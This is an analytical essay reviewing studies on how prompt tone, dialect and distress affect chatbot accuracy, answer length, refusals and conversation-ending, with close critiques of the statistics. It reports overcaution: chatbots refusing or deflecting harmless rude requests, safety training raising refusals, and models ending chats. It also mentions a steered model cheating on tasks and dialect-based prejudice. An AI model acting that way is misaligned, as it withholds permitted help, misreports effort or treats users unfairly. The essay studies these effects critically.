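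Early versions of their chatbot became too cautious. Many gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy or professional help when a user expressed "any level of displeasure at all". The team concluded that it had trained too much on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness. The KL penalty did little to limit how far training changed the model, because the team had set it very low and thought it might be unnecessary. Using more helpfulness prompts in the reinforcement-learning stage partly solved the problem.

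This is the Anthropic work's closest evidence that tone triggers caution, but it is weak. Recommending therapy is different from refusing to answer. The users may have been displeased with their lives and not with the chatbot, which would make their displeasure part of what they were discussing. The team also mentioned the behaviour only in passing and didn't report a comparison of the same request with and without the displeasure.

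When Irpan and colleagues used consistency training to make Gemini 2.5 Flash resist jailbreaks, the model also refused more harmless requests. This suggests that safety training can make a model react to surface features of a prompt, but those harmless requests resembled dangerous ones, unlike a rude question about a Python loop.

The idea that hostile wording alone leads to refusals is therefore a hypothesis with a believable mechanism. To test it directly, researchers could take two models that differ only in whether their preference training included the adversarial conversations, and count how often each refuses the same harmless requests in neutral and hostile wording. If the hypothesis is right, hostile wording should increase refusals more in the model trained on those conversations.

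## Do polite or rude prompts change how often chatbots are right?

Researchers have tested the effect of tone on accuracy mostly with multiple-choice exams. Averaged over many questions, accuracy with polite and rude prompts usually differs by only a few points, and neither tone is consistently better. On a single question, though, changing "please" to "I order you" can make a large difference. In one test, some smaller models did much worse when the prompt contained flattery or a threat, but most of this drop disappeared when the researchers changed the wording and let the models reason before answering.

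### Eight levels of politeness

In *Should We Respect LLMs?* (2024), Yin and colleagues wrote prompts at eight levels of politeness and asked native speakers to rank them. They then put 5,700 English exam questions from MMLU to several models at each level. These are the percentages correct at five of the levels:

| Politeness | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 70B, chat | Llama 2 70B, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
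| 8 (most polite) | 60.0 | 75.8 | 55.1 | 54.7 |
| 4 | 57.9 | 79.1 | 51.7 | 52.3 |
| 3 | 59.4 | 73.9 | 49.0 | 53.5 |
| 2 | 57.1 | 76.6 | 51.3 | 54.1 |
| 1 (rudest) | 51.9 | 76.5 | 28.4 | 51.2 |

GPT-3.5 scored 8 points lower with the rudest prompt than with the most polite one, and Llama 2 Chat's score fell by almost half. GPT-4 did slightly better with the rudest prompt. Its best and worst scores were five points apart and came from neighbouring politeness levels, 4 and 3. With 5,700 questions, that gap is too large to put down to chance, but rudeness doesn't explain it either, because GPT-4 did better at the two levels ruder than level 3. Each level had only one wording, so something else about the level-3 prompt may have caused the drop.

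The two versions of Llama 2 provide the most relevant evidence about RLHF. Across all eight politeness levels, the chat model's scores varied by 27 points and the base model's by less than 4. Without the rudest prompt, the chat model's scores varied by 6.2 points and the base model's by 2.5. The training that turned the base model into the chat model therefore seems to have made its accuracy depend more on politeness, but the comparison can't isolate RLHF, for the reasons given earlier.

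Refusals could explain much of Llama 2 Chat's sharp drop in score on the rudest prompt, which included the sentence "Answer this question you scumbag!" In a separate test of social bias, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-3.5 often refused to respond to the rudest prompt, while GPT-4 rarely did. If Llama 2 Chat had refused 45% of the exam questions and answered the rest as accurately as at level 2, it would have scored 28%. Such refusals would fit the idea that safety training teaches models to be more cautious when a prompt is hostile. But Swallow 70B, a Japanese model without RLHF, also lost 5 points between the two rudest levels on Japanese questions, so an insult can lower accuracy somewhat even without RLHF.

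*Should We Respect LLMs?* also scored replies leniently, counting a reply as correct if the right option appeared anywhere in it. A reply that discussed all four options would be marked correct even if it chose the wrong one. A tone that produced longer replies could therefore raise the score without making the model right more often.

### Fifty questions, tested twice

In the first version of *Mind Your Tone*, from October 2025, Om Dobariya and Akhil Kumar reported that GPT-4o was more accurate when prompts were rude. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research feature to write 50 questions and the answer key, and told GPT-4o to reply with only a letter. It got 80.8% right with very polite prompts and 84.8% with very rude ones.

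The 2026 version of *Mind Your Tone* includes another round of the 50-question test, which they ran in February. The percentages for GPT-4o, each averaged over ten runs, were:

| Test | Very polite | Polite | Neutral | Rude | Very rude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 paper | 80.8 | 81.4 | 82.2 | 82.8 | 84.8 |
| February 2026 rerun | 82.2 | 81.8 | 80.4 | 80.6 | 82.6 |

In the rerun, the advantage of very rude over very polite prompts shrank from 4 points to 0.4. The steady rise in accuracy from polite to rude prompts also disappeared, and neutral prompts fell from the middle to last place. Very polite prompts did significantly worse than neutral ones in the first test (p = 0.002) but significantly better in the rerun (p = 0.023).

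Such results contradict each other partly because the significance tests treated each of the ten runs as separate evidence, although every run used the same 50 questions. Suppose an insult happens to make GPT-4o answer two more questions correctly. It will probably do this in most runs, raising the rude score by about 4 points each time, so a test that compares runs will give a tiny p-value. This p-value is evidence that the result would recur with the same questions, insults and model, but only weak evidence about whether rudeness would help with other questions.

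To find that out, the statistical test has to treat the questions as the sample. If only two questions change, chance alone would move both in the same direction half the time, just as two coin tosses match half the time. At least six questions would have to change, all in the same direction, to pass the usual 5% threshold. On a 50-question test, that would be a gap of 12 percentage points, three times the gap that made rudeness look helpful.

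The rerun used the same kind of test on a model with the same name but didn't reproduce the original pattern. The 2026 paper attributes most of GPT-4o's variation between tones to noise. The model might also have changed between the tests while keeping its name.

The rude prompts also contained polite wording, because every prompt began with a standard instruction that included the words "Please answer this multiple-choice question". In one very rude prompt, this instruction came before "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?"

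Dobariya and Kumar gave the 50 questions to three other models in 2026. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 84% with neutral prompts and 92% with very rude ones, a difference of four questions. It gave the same answers in every run, so repeating the test added no information. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored between 97.2% and 99.2%, and GPT-5-nano scored at least 99.2% with every tone. *Mind Your Tone* suggests that more advanced models may be unaffected by tone, but the questions may be too easy to show an effect.

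### Flattery and threats on 570 questions

A larger test in the same paper supports that suspicion about easy questions. It used ten questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects and added flattery and threats to the five original tones. The flattery included a claim that the model was never wrong, and the threats included "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you."

In July, Kumar and Dobariya retested the same models on the same 570 questions for *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026). This time they told the models to show their reasoning step by step before choosing a letter, and they wrote new openings of similar length for all seven tones. In the table, the first number is the percentage correct in the earlier test and the second is the percentage correct in July.

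| Tone | GPT-4o | GPT-5-nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 80.8 → 88.6 | 78.1 → 86.3 | 89.8 → 89.2 | 60.5 → 86.8 |
| Very polite | 81.0 → 88.5 | 80.3 → 86.3 | 90.0 → 88.5 | 72.6 → 86.5 |
| Polite | 81.0 → 88.7 | 81.1 → 86.2 | 89.9 → 89.0 | 73.0 → 87.7 |
| Neutral | 81.3 → 87.8 | 82.4 → 86.4 | 89.4 → 90.1 | 70.9 → 88.2 |
| Rude | 81.0 → 89.0 | 79.8 → 86.8 | 90.3 → 87.7 | 72.5 → 85.3 |
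| Very rude | 81.2 → 88.2 | 78.0 → 87.0 | 90.0 → 87.7 | 67.0 → 86.0 |
| Threatening | 79.3 → 88.7 | 71.2 → 86.9 | 90.7 → 88.6 | 64.2 → 87.0 |

In the earlier test, tone had a large effect on two of the models. Threats lowered GPT-5-nano's score by 11 points compared with neutral prompts, or about 63 questions out of 570. Flash Lite got 59 fewer questions right with flattery, 38 fewer with threats, and 22 fewer with very rude prompts. Because Flash Lite's answers didn't vary between runs, Dobariya and Kumar compared its results question by question, and all three drops remained significant after they corrected for several comparisons. These effects are probably real, at least for those prompts.

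An easy test can also hide the effect of tone. GPT-5-nano scored 99.6% on the original 50 questions with both neutral and very rude prompts. On the 570 harder questions, it scored 4.4 points lower with very rude prompts than with neutral ones.

The effects on the other two models were much smaller. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1.3 points higher with threats than with neutral prompts, and a comparison of runs gave a p-value of 0.004. But that is a difference of only seven or eight questions. If the threats changed the result on 5% of the questions, chance alone would produce a net difference at least that large about one time in six.

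*Mind Your Tone* also reports significant tone effects for this model in 39 of the 57 subjects. But each subject had only ten questions, so even the largest differences, 18 to 23 points, amount to about two questions. The paper acknowledges that this evidence is weak.

Dobariya and Kumar suggest that GPT-5-nano treats hostile prompts as possible attempts to get round its safety rules, which leaves less of its reasoning for the question. They call their general account of how tone selects a mode of reasoning speculative. They calculated accuracy as correct answers divided by all questions, so a refusal would count as a mistake. The published scores don't show whether threats made GPT-5-nano choose wrong options or give no usable answer.

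### The July test

When the models reasoned before answering, GPT-5-nano scored slightly higher with threats than with neutral prompts, and its scores for all seven tones were within 0.8 points of each other. Flash Lite's spread across tones fell from 12.5 points to 3, and its score with flattery rose from 60.5% to 86.8%.

A strange opening may affect a model more when it answers with only a letter, because it can't work through the problem in writing first. When it answers step by step, most of the text just before the final letter is about the question, not the insult or threat. This is a plausible reason for the change, but Kumar and Dobariya also changed the openings. In the new threat, for example, they tell the model that its environment will be wiped but don't call it a scumbag, as they did in one of the old threats. Testing each set of openings with each kind of answer could separate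 the two causes.

The new openings also differ in more than tone. The polite one includes an instruction to evaluate the question carefully. The rude one contains the line "Do not waste my time or give any extra text" and a demand for an immediate answer. Those instructions count as content under the earlier test of the indifferent clerk. Even the neutral opening includes a request for a single letter, which conflicts with the instruction to show every step.

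Flash Lite did best with the neutral opening and worst with the rude one. Kumar and Dobariya found 25 questions that it answered correctly after the neutral opening but not after the rude one. In about 20 of these, it chose a plausible wrong option, often after taking a shortcut. On a physics question about launching something from a moving truck, it applied the standard 45-degree rule after the rude opening and dismissed the truck's speed as irrelevant. After the neutral opening, it worked through the calculus and got the answer right. A person told to hurry might make the same mistake, even if the instruction was polite.

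The overall gap was 17 questions, so Flash Lite must also have got about 8 questions right with the rude opening and wrong with the neutral one. If either opening were equally likely to be the one that led to the right answer on each of those 33 questions, a split as uneven as 25 to 8 would occur about once in 200 tries. That is fairly strong evidence of a difference between the two openings, but not strong evidence that rudeness caused it. Picking the best and worst of seven tones also makes the evidence for a difference look stronger than it is.

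The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash give another reason for doubt, because its ranking of tones by accuracy almost reversed between two tests. Neutral prompts came last in the earlier test and first in July, while rude prompts fell from second to last. Both tests found a significant overall effect of tone when they compared runs. Since the rankings conflict, the result probably depends on the exact wording and the kind of answer the model has to give, rather than on rudeness in general.

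Kumar and Dobariya repeat the explanation that RLHF makes models sensitive to tone by exposing them to vast amounts of human conversation. That description fits the web text used to train the base model better than RLHF, and because they tested finished chatbots, they can't tell which stage of training was responsible.

### A test with more questions per subject

Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, used better statistics. They gave 1,446 MMLU questions from six subjects to GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. They took the polite opening, the rude opening ("You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?") and the instruction to answer with only a letter from the 2025 version of *Mind Your Tone*. The neutral version had no opening. They asked each question ten times in each tone and averaged the ten results before calculating the uncertainty,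 so the repeated runs didn't count as extra questions.

The study made 54 comparisons between tones within single subjects. Only four had a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero, and chance alone would produce two or three. Cai and colleagues didn't correct for the number of comparisons, so most of these four results deserve little confidence.

There are still some signs that this insult did a little harm. Of the 36 comparisons that involved it, the neutral or polite prompt did better in 27 and the rude one in only 5. The comparisons aren't independent, because the polite and neutral prompts were compared with the same answers to the rude prompt, and all three models received the same questions.

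The best evidence that tone matters comes from Llama 4 Scout, which scored 1.9 points higher with neutral prompts than with rude ones on 1,015 questions in history, philosophy and law (95% interval 0.7 to 3.1). That difference would remain significant after a strict correction for the 18 comparisons that combined several subjects. GPT-4o mini scored 3.1 points higher with neutral prompts than with rude ones in philosophy, but it also scored 2.1 points higher with neutral prompts than with very polite ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash had no significant differences, although its intervals include effects of a point or two.

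The formula Cai and colleagues give should centre each interval on its estimate, but several published intervals are off-centre, so some entries in their results are probably misprints. The significant results don't have this problem. A more basic limit is that the study tested rudeness with only one sentence, so its findings may apply to "You poor creature" but not to "you useless machine".

### Large swings on single questions

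An average can also hide effects that cancel out. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, a Wharton School study, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) looked for such effects by asking each question 100 times in each wording. They used GPQA Diamond, 198 difficult science questions on which experts with PhDs in the field average about 65%. One prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another began "I order you to answer the following question".

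The researchers first counted the questions that each model got right most of the time. GPT-4o scored about 4 points higher when given an order than when asked with "please", which could be chance, while GPT-4o mini scored 6.6 points higher with "please". When the researchers instead required the right answer in all 100 attempts, GPT-4o scored the same with both wordings, and GPT-4o mini's scores differed by 1.5 points. By that standard, removing an instruction about how to format the answer had a larger effect, lowering GPT-4o's score by 8.6 points and GPT-4o mini's by 12.1.

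GPT-4o's share of correct attempts on one question differed by 61 percentage points between the two wordings. On another question, it differed by 63 points in the opposite direction. Chance alone wouldn't produce gaps that large in 100 attempts per wording.

Meincke and colleagues list the ten questions with the largest differences in accuracy in each direction. GPT-4o's accuracy on these 20 questions changed by an average of 36 points, but the gains and losses almost cancelled out. If its accuracy on the other 178 questions had stayed the same, its average over all 198 would have changed by only 0.4 points.

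Even if tone has little effect on average, it may matter for a particular question. But users can't tell in advance whether politeness will help or hurt, so it isn't a reliable way to get the right answer. The differences on individual questions may not be due to politeness at all, since any two wordings might produce similar differences. Sadrieh's finding that much of the variability comes from particular combinations of wording and question supports this possibility. To isolate tone, an experiment would need several polite wordings and several commanding ones, so that it could compare the difference between tones with the variation within each tone.

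### Three languages and a quality score

For *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) compiled PLUM, a collection of 1,500 prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish, with 100 for each of five categories in each language. Two categories are polite (friendly or deferential), two are rude (blunt or contemptuous), and the fifth is a plain command, such as "Explain quantum entanglement." They collected 22,500 answers from Gemini Pro, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek Chat and Llama 3, some at the start of a conversation and some after earlier polite or rude messages.

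The study didn't measure whether these answers were correct. Its quality score runs from 0 to 1 and averages eight automatic measures, including grammar, readability, conciseness and how closely each sentence relates to the next. A fluent answer full of false statements could do well. Averaging the published scores over the five models gives:

| Language | Friendly | Deferential | Blunt | Contemptuous | Plain command |
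|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.595 | 0.598 | 0.599 | 0.609 | 0.628 |
| Hindi | 0.511 | 0.547 | 0.517 | 0.503 | 0.530 |
| Spanish | 0.503 | 0.522 | 0.589 | 0.552 | 0.544 |

In English, plain commands did best, and polite prompts scored about the same as rude ones. In Hindi, deferential prompts had the highest average. In Spanish, blunt prompts did best with all five models. Mehta and colleagues relate these patterns to cultural norms, such as a tradition of indirectness in Hindi and greater acceptance of assertive speech in Spanish.

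They also report that politeness improved quality by up to 11%. The closest match in the English results compares conversations rather than single prompts. Llama 3 averaged 0.639 after a polite conversation and 0.578 after a rude one, a difference of nearly 11%. GPT-4o mini averaged 0.620 and 0.611, respectively.

The scoring method could produce some of these differences. One of the eight measures checks whether the answer agrees with the text of the prompt. One contemptuous prompt reads, "You probably do not even understand quantum entanglement, but explain it anyway." A good explanation might seem to contradict the first half of that sentence and lose points, even if the model would have given a polite user the same explanation. The readability formula was designed for English, which makes comparisons between languages less reliable. PLUM's prompts would be useful for testing accuracy,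 but its published scores can't show whether tone affects accuracy.

### Models released in 2026

The newest models these studies tested for accuracy, GPT-5-nano and the Gemini 2.5 models, came out in 2025. The studies provide no sound evidence about how the chatbots that replaced them respond to insults or threats.

*Does Being Rude to AI Work?* (Bennett, 2026), a blog post from Arize AI, which sells tools for testing AI systems, compared polite, neutral and hostile prompts on six models. Bennett reports that rude prompts appeared to shorten answers, but that much of this effect disappeared when he separated tone from instructions to keep answers short. This supports the concern about the rude opening in the July test, although his finding is about the length of answers, not their accuracy.

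New tests would also need harder questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash already scored about 90% on the MMLU sample, and a stronger model might get nearly all of it right whatever the tone of the prompt.

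## What else changes with tone, and which changes are faults?

A multiple-choice test checks only whether a reply ends with the right letter, not whether the model explained its answer, left out a warning or ended the conversation afterwards. Some of these things may change with tone, but the evidence is weaker than press coverage suggests, and some of the changes would be good service.

### Answer length and the 44.3% figure

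In their July 2026 test of 570 exam questions, Kumar and Dobariya also recorded how long the answers were, because companies that build on these models pay by the token. They asked every question ten times in each of seven tones. They turned off Gemini's separate hidden reasoning, so its counts cover only text that a user could read. GPT-5-nano's counts probably include hidden reasoning too. These are the average numbers of tokens per answer:

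| Tone | GPT-4o | GPT-5-nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 291 | 1,373 | 928 | 1,943 |
| Very polite | 286 | 1,379 | 895 | 1,979 |
| Polite | 277 | 1,366 | 939 | 2,195 |
| Neutral | 270 | 1,216 | 800 | 1,222 |
| Rude | 223 | 1,199 | 725 | 1,652 |
| Very rude | 261 | 1,278 | 798 | 1,822 |
| Threatening | 261 | 1,234 | 942 | 1,605 |

*Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy*, a November 2026 Fortune article by Quiroz-Gutierrez, reported that tone can change the computing resources a chatbot uses by as much as 44.3%. That figure comes from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite alone, whose answers averaged 2,195 tokens after the polite opening and 1,222 after the neutral one. The difference is 44.3% of the larger average, which means the polite opening made answers about 80% longer than the neutral one did. Neither opening is rude. For the other three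 models, the gap between the longest and shortest averages ranged from 13% to 23%.

Kumar told Fortune that rude and threatening language produces shorter answers, while polite and flattering language produces longer ones. That is true of the two OpenAI models, but Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote its longest answers after threats, and Flash Lite's answers to each of the three hostile openings were at least 31% longer than its answers to the neutral one.

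The differences are too large to be random variation between replies. GPT-4o's average for the rude opening stayed between 218 and 235 tokens in all ten runs, and its average for the neutral opening never fell below 267. But rudeness may not have caused the differences. All three hostile openings tell the model to hurry, and two also forbid extra text or "useless commentary", so a model that writes less may simply be following instructions. The flattering and very polite openings contain no instruction about length, and their averages differ by less than 4% in every model, although one praises the model's "infinite wisdom" and the other just says hello and hopes its day is going well. This fits Bennett's finding about requests to be brief.

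Length is also a poor guide to effort. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash both gave their shortest answers after the rude opening, but GPT-4o got slightly more questions right than after any other opening, while Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 14 fewer right than after the neutral one. A few rambling answers can also distort the average length. On one physics question, Flash Lite wrote 435 tokens after the rude opening and 10,358 after the neutral one. About 60 answers of that length, out of 570, could produce the whole gap between its polite and neutral averages.

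Some answers do look like a loss of effort. One business ethics question was missing a statement. After the neutral opening, Flash Lite inferred what the statement probably said and chose the right option in 974 tokens. After the rude opening, it used 126 tokens and wrote that the answer could not be determined. On a chemistry question, it checked its work after the neutral opening and found a pair of electrons that it missed after the rude opening, when it took a shortcut. Kumar and Dobariya picked these examples from questions where the rude opening led to a mistake, so they show what a drop in effort can look like but not how often it happens.

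### The study behind the reports of "flat" answers

In spring 2026, news stories made a stronger claim when reporting on the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), a study of 56 models by Richard Ren and colleagues. PCWorld's *Rude to ChatGPT?* (2026) reported that berating a chatbot made its responses "more flat and perfunctory" and made it far more likely to press a stop button. Fortune (2026) wrote that models try to end conversations "that make them miserable".

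The study's main measure is a score for what it calls functional wellbeing. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, a philosopher's assessment of this kind of evidence, explains how it works. The researchers put transcripts of two conversations in front of a model, labelled as if it had taken part in them, and asked which one had made it "more happy / less sad". The model could answer only A or B. From many such choices, they estimated an average score μ for each conversation and a spread σ, which shows how much its score varies. In the standard form of this method, the chance of choosing A is

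P(A chosen over B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, the Center for AI Safety gives coding an average score of +0.70 and conversations with violent threats −1.33. If both had a spread of 1, a model would choose the coding conversation about 92% of the time.

According to the study, berating lowers the score and thanking raises it. But the Center's list of scores for common kinds of conversation has no entry for insults, and its other entries suggest that the score depends heavily on subject matter. Conversations with a user in crisis score −1.34, almost the same as those with violent threats. Writing good news scores +1.09 and writing bad news −0.12. A low score therefore isn't evidence that the user got worse help, unless chatbots also give worse help to people in crisis and people writing bad news.

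The researchers also asked models to rate single conversations from 1 (very unhappy) to 7 (very happy). Across 42 models, these ratings had an average correlation of 0.47 with the scores from the paired choices, so one measure accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other. Williams argues that the answers might reflect a preference, a judgement about the conversation or a role the model is playing, and that the experiments don't distinguish these from anything like pleasure or pain. The Center itself says that current systems aren't necessarily conscious.

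For someone who wants a loan calculated, it matters more whether the flat answers were also worse. PCWorld gives no figure for the flatness, and it reports the study's caveat that being nice to a chatbot doesn't improve the quality of its answers. So the study is some evidence that hostility changes a chatbot's manner, but very little evidence that it changes the substance of the help.

### Refusing and ending conversations

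Refusal is a clearer failure, because the user gets no answer. The best evidence that an insult can cause a refusal is still the politeness test, which used models that are now several generations old. Llama 2 Chat and GPT-3.5 often refused the rudest prompt, but GPT-4 rarely did.

Ren and colleagues tested something close to refusal. They told models about a stop button, a function that ends the conversation, and said they could use it "at any point if you wish". Models used it more in the kinds of conversation they scored as less happy, although Williams notes that the relationship was much stronger in some models than in others. He also suggests a simpler explanation, which is that a model trained to treat certain topics as inappropriate may both end those conversations and call them sad, largely regardless of how the user behaves.

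A smaller experiment tested abuse separately. Kuber Mehta (2026), in *AI Can Hang Up Now, It Still Takes the Abuse*, ran 208 scripted conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and in 96 of them gave the model a tool for ending the chat. The scripted user kept going for five to eight messages whatever the model replied. These are the results with the tool:

| The user's behaviour | Conversations the model ended |
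|---|---|
| Asks to end the chat | 12 of 12 |
| Keeps asking for harmful content | 8 of 16 |
| Sends endless "what" or "ping" messages | 2 of 8 |
| Is rude but wants a task done | 2 of 12 |
| Insults the model, with growing hostility | 0 of 16 |
| Claims authority ("you exist to serve me") | 0 of 12 |
| Begs the model not to leave | 0 of 12 |
| Is in distress | 0 of 8 |

The model never left because of abuse alone, but the sample is small. A model that ended one in six abusive conversations would still end none out of 16 about 5% of the time. The two exits with rude users who wanted a task done are more worrying, because those users should get help regardless of tone. These exits may be due to chance, since two exits placed at random among the 28 conversations in the rude and abusive groups would both land in the rude group about 17% of the time.

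The instructions probably explain much of the difference between the two studies. Ren and colleagues let models leave whenever they wished. Mehta told Claude to leave only if the user asked or, as a last resort, after it had tried to redirect persistent abuse or harmful requests. With the tool available, Claude was also slightly more conciliatory towards abusive users, by 0.47 points on a five-point scale, though the 95% interval runs from 0.02 to 0.92 and another copy of the same model gave the ratings.

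Mehta took these conditions from a real feature that Anthropic added to its consumer app in August 2025. It let Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 close a chat in rare cases, and Anthropic introduced it partly because it was uncertain about the models' moral status. Anthropic told the models not to close a chat when a user might be about to harm themselves or someone else. A user whose chat is closed can start another. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot had a blunter rule to stop responding during confrontation, stress or tension with the user, and people complained that it ended conversations too often.

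Anthropic has since put some responsibility on users as well. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that a usage policy in force since November 2026 bans sustained and needless abuse or cruelty towards its models. Typing "you useless machine" once, above a question about a loan, falls far short of what the policy bans.

### Could hostility reduce effort from the inside?

Researchers have also looked inside models for states that might link a user's hostility to the quality of the model's work. Williams describes an Anthropic study by Sofroniew and colleagues, who found patterns of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to 171 emotion concepts. When they strengthened the pattern for "desperate", the model became more likely to cheat on tasks. Williams also describes a study by Han and colleagues, who found a pattern in a small open model that was linked to failure. Strengthening it made the model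 refuse more requests, doubt its answers more and get stuck in loops of self-correction.

If an insult activated either pattern strongly enough, it could lower the quality of an answer. But the researchers strengthened the patterns directly rather than by typing insults, and an insult may have only a slight effect. The patterns also respond to content. Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model a calm sentence about taking Tylenol for back pain and changed only the number of milligrams. As the dose became dangerous, the activity moved from the pleasant end of the scale towards the unpleasant one, much as a competent pharmacist would become alarmed.

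Such states don't seem to come from RLHF alone. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) cites work by Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, who found what they call a "pain direction" in 25 models, including base models. This direction responds to harm aimed at the model, such as repeated rejection of its work. Later training may still strengthen or weaken its effect on the chatbot's behavior.

### Three borrowers

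The £12,000 loan example helps us decide which changes count against the aim, because the help consists of identifiable pieces: the monthly payment of £232, the total interest of about £1,920 and a reminder about fees.

Suppose a frightened woman writes that she signed for the loan yesterday, hasn't slept, and thinks she may have ruined her family. A good reply is gentle. It might say that worry is understandable after signing for that much money, then give her the same figures it would give anyone else. If she lives in Britain, it should probably add that borrowers usually have 14 days to withdraw from a loan like this. That is useful to anyone who signed yesterday, so a chatbot that mentioned it only to frightened people would be giving calm ones worse service.

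The gentle reply becomes a fault if it withholds facts from her, for instance by saying that everything will be fine and leaving out the interest. This is a realistic danger, since the models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be warm showed the largest increase in errors when users were sad.

If a man adds "you useless machine" to the question and gets only "£232", while a neutral user also gets the interest and the reminder about fees, his answer is correct but he has received worse service. The insult is no evidence that he already knows about the fees. He may be rude because the chatbot has already failed him, which is a reason to take more care. If he had written "no waffle, you useless machine", the chatbot could reasonably drop the explanation, because he asked it to.

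A third user types "12k 6% 5y monthly?" and gets "About £232, plus any fees." That is much shorter than the neutral user's answer, but I think it's good service. A curt tone is a reason to cut the explanation, since she probably wants a number and can ask for the working. The words "plus any fees" should stay, though, because a curt tone is a weak reason to cut something that would be expensive to miss. If one curt borrower in 20 would otherwise overlook a £300 fee, leaving out those three words would cost curt borrowers £15 each on average and save them about a second of reading.

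### Tone as information, and the case for equal effort

The best argument for adapting to tone is that a chatbot that ignores it throws away evidence about what people need. If x is the request, t the tone and U(a) how well answer a serves the user, then

average over t of max_a E[U(a) | x, t] ≥ max_a E[U(a) | x]

The left side is the best the chatbot can do if it picks an answer for each tone, and the right side is the best it can do with one answer for everyone. The left side can't be smaller, because a chatbot that takes tone into account can still give everyone the same answer.

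Suppose 100 curt users and 100 chatty users ask about a loan. Of the curt users, 70 want a single line and 30 want the full working, and the numbers are reversed for the chatty users. If everyone gets the full working, 100 people get what they wanted. If the chatbot gives curt users a single line and chatty users the full working, 140 do. Identical answers would leave 40 more people with the wrong kind of reply, so it seems wrong to call them fair.

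This argument holds only if the chatbot reads tone correctly and U measures what users need, but in practice U might measure what raters happened to like. Even then, the argument is only about averages. The 30 curt users who wanted the full working would have got it from a chatbot that treated everyone alike, and they lose it because of what other curt users tend to want.

The case for equal effort is strongest here. People don't choose their tone to request a level of service, and what counts as blunt varies between languages and cultures. A user may be curt because she is holding a baby and typing with one hand. She wouldn't know that her tone had affected the answer, and if the chatbot checked her sum less carefully or left out a warning, she couldn't tell from the reply that she should ask for more.

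Asking whether the user could notice a change and easily undo it settles much of the disagreement about which changes are faults. Users can see that a reply is too short, too gentle or too formal, and can ask the chatbot to change it. But they would have to know the answer already to notice that it had skipped a check or left out a fee. So I think tone can reasonably influence the manner and length of a reply, but shouldn't influence how carefully the model works or which important facts it includes. Developers could still let a chatbot end a conversation over sustained abuse, but it should say that it is doing so, so that the user can look for help elsewhere. If it instead gave careless answers without saying so, the user might rely on them.

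## Do people who write in dialect, with errors or in distress get worse help?

It is much easier to leave an insult out of a prompt than to stop writing in the dialect you grew up with, avoid mistakes in a second language or sound calm during a medical scare. Researchers have found that chatbots judge people more harshly for writing in African American English, that some chatbots gave worse answers to users who said they had little education, and that typing errors and stray spaces changed medical advice. These findings are weaker evidence of worse help than they sound, because several of the experiments measured something other than help and the models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

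### Judging people by their dialect

Sociolinguists sometimes play people recordings in two dialects and ask what each speaker is like. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted this method for language models in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into Standard American English, and put both versions into prompts such as "A person who says … tends to be". One pair is "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". They then compared how likely the model was to continue each version with a given adjective. For example, if "lazy" had a probability of 2% after the tweet and 1% after its translation, the model would associate the dialect with laziness.

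The prompts never mention race, and the two versions mean the same thing, so the dialect gives no information about what the person did or wants. Yet GPT-4 associated the dialect most strongly with the adjectives suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude and ignorant. When the researchers asked directly about African Americans, the top five adjectives were passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic and brilliant.

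The dialect also affected the models' hypothetical decisions. Across the 12 models tested, the jobs most associated with African American English included cook and guard, and the least associated included professor and economist. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of the time if the text was in African American English and 62.1% if it was in Standard American English.

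Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 to see what human feedback had changed. They scored each model's top adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| What the prompt contained | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| An open mention of African Americans | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Text in African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Open stereotypes became much more positive after training on human feedback, but the small change in judgements based on dialect could easily be chance. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers know about open racism and train against it, but don't check for hidden racism. Raters would struggle to catch hidden racism because they only compare answers to the same prompt. If a model suggests "cook" to one person and "professor" to another, neither answer looks wrong by itself.

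This comparison covers only one pair of models, and GPT-3.5 had supervised fine-tuning as well as human feedback, so it is weak evidence about RLHF. Choosing an adjective for someone is also different from helping them, since a chatbot might associate their dialect with laziness and still calculate a loan for them correctly.

The prejudice persists in some newer models. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model to rate tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The models rated the African American English versions more negatively, especially when given both versions of a tweet together. This increase would matter more for a program that ranks job applicants than for a chatbot answering one person. The study used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets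 as Hofmann and colleagues, so it extends their finding to newer models but not to other kinds of writing.

Kondapally and colleagues also found that naming the dialect in the prompt made the ratings worse, whereas Hofmann and colleagues had found that naming African Americans led models to praise them. Perhaps models have learned to avoid negative judgments when a prompt names a racial group, but not when it names a dialect.

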